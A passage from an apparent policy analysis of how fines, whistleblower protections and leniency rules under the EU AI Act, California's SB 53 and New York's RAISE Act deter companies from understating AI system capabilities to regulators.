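| Large, turnover €400 million | €15 million | 13% | €7.5 million | 27% |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €120 million | €3.6 million | 56% | €1.2 million | No chance is high enough |
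| Small, turnover €20 million | €0.6 million | No chance is high enough | €0.2 million | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the company profits even if it is certain to be caught. A small firm's saving may be smaller too, but some compliance costs are about the same for any company. The lower maximum protects start-ups from ruin but deters them only weakly.

The calculation leaves out the fact that a company that is caught also has to comply, so it may lose the saving as well as paying the fine. If it loses the whole €2 million, the first threshold falls from 13% to about 12% (2/17) and the second from 27% to about 21% (2/9.5). Withdrawal from the market or the loss of public contracts could cost much more than either. The calculation also leaves out the likelihood of a smaller fine, which would raise the thresholds. Authorities rarely start with the maximum, and they have to weigh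 the gravity of the breach, the company's size, any financial gain, its cooperation and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. If the fine in the second row were €3 million instead of €15 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%.

Public applicants may not face fines at all, because each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. If a police department is fined, the money comes out of the same public budget that pays for policing.

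### False statements and whistleblowers in state AI laws

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they are following their published safety framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which resembles the test in *Copes*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

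By the same arithmetic, a single $1 million penalty could never outweigh a $2 million saving, and a $3 million penalty would do so only if the chance of detection were above 67%. Penalties for several violations could add up to more. For the largest developers, though, the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more than the amount.

Whistleblowers could do more than larger fines to deter understatement, because they raise the chance of detection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. These employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. The law does not protect other staff, such as a sales engineer who knows that a product does more than its description says. Staff in New York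 have to rely on the state's general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

### Honest errors and the cost of owning up

The oversight body should correct the system's category even if the applicant made an honest mistake, because the system's capabilities are the same whether or not the understatement was deliberate. But an applicant who discovers the mistake and doesn't report it is concealing it, so the rules should make it easy to report a mistake once it is discovered.

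Large fines can discourage companies from admitting that they understated what a system can do. Suppose a company discovers its mistake and sees a 10% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it €15 million. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of €1.5 million. If the regulator halves the fine for companies that come forward, confessing costs €7.5 million, so the company keeps quiet. Doubling all the fines doesn't help, because keeping quiet then costs €3 million and confessing costs €15 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the discount has to exceed 90% for confessing to cost less than keeping quiet.

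The AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company notified them of the breach, but it sets no particular discount, so a company's lawyer would find it hard to recommend confession. A firmer rule would waive the fine for a company that reports a mistake promptly and before any investigation, corrects the category and stops using the undisclosed function. The regulator could still take back the money the company had saved, so that nobody profited by understating a system and confessing later. Yet on these figures, even repaying €2 million costs more than the expected cost of staying silent. If random checks raised the chance of detection to 20%, the expected cost of silence would be €3 million, and confession would be cheaper. Leniency therefore works best alongside regular audits.

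Self-reporting is worth protecting because it is how the US surveillance court learned of the faults in the bulk programmes, though sometimes only after years of violations. A deadline would help, such as the three working days that the city board's conditions allow for reporting breaches. Only applicants who met the deadline would receive full leniency.

In the city camera example, the board could accept that the department had copied the vendor's product name in good faith, and simply move the software to the stricter category and hold the missed public hearing. The vendor, however, knew what the software could do. If its signed statement had left out description search, a contract clause could require it to repay the year's fees. That would put the cost on the party best able to describe the product, and residents would not pay a fine for having been misinformed.
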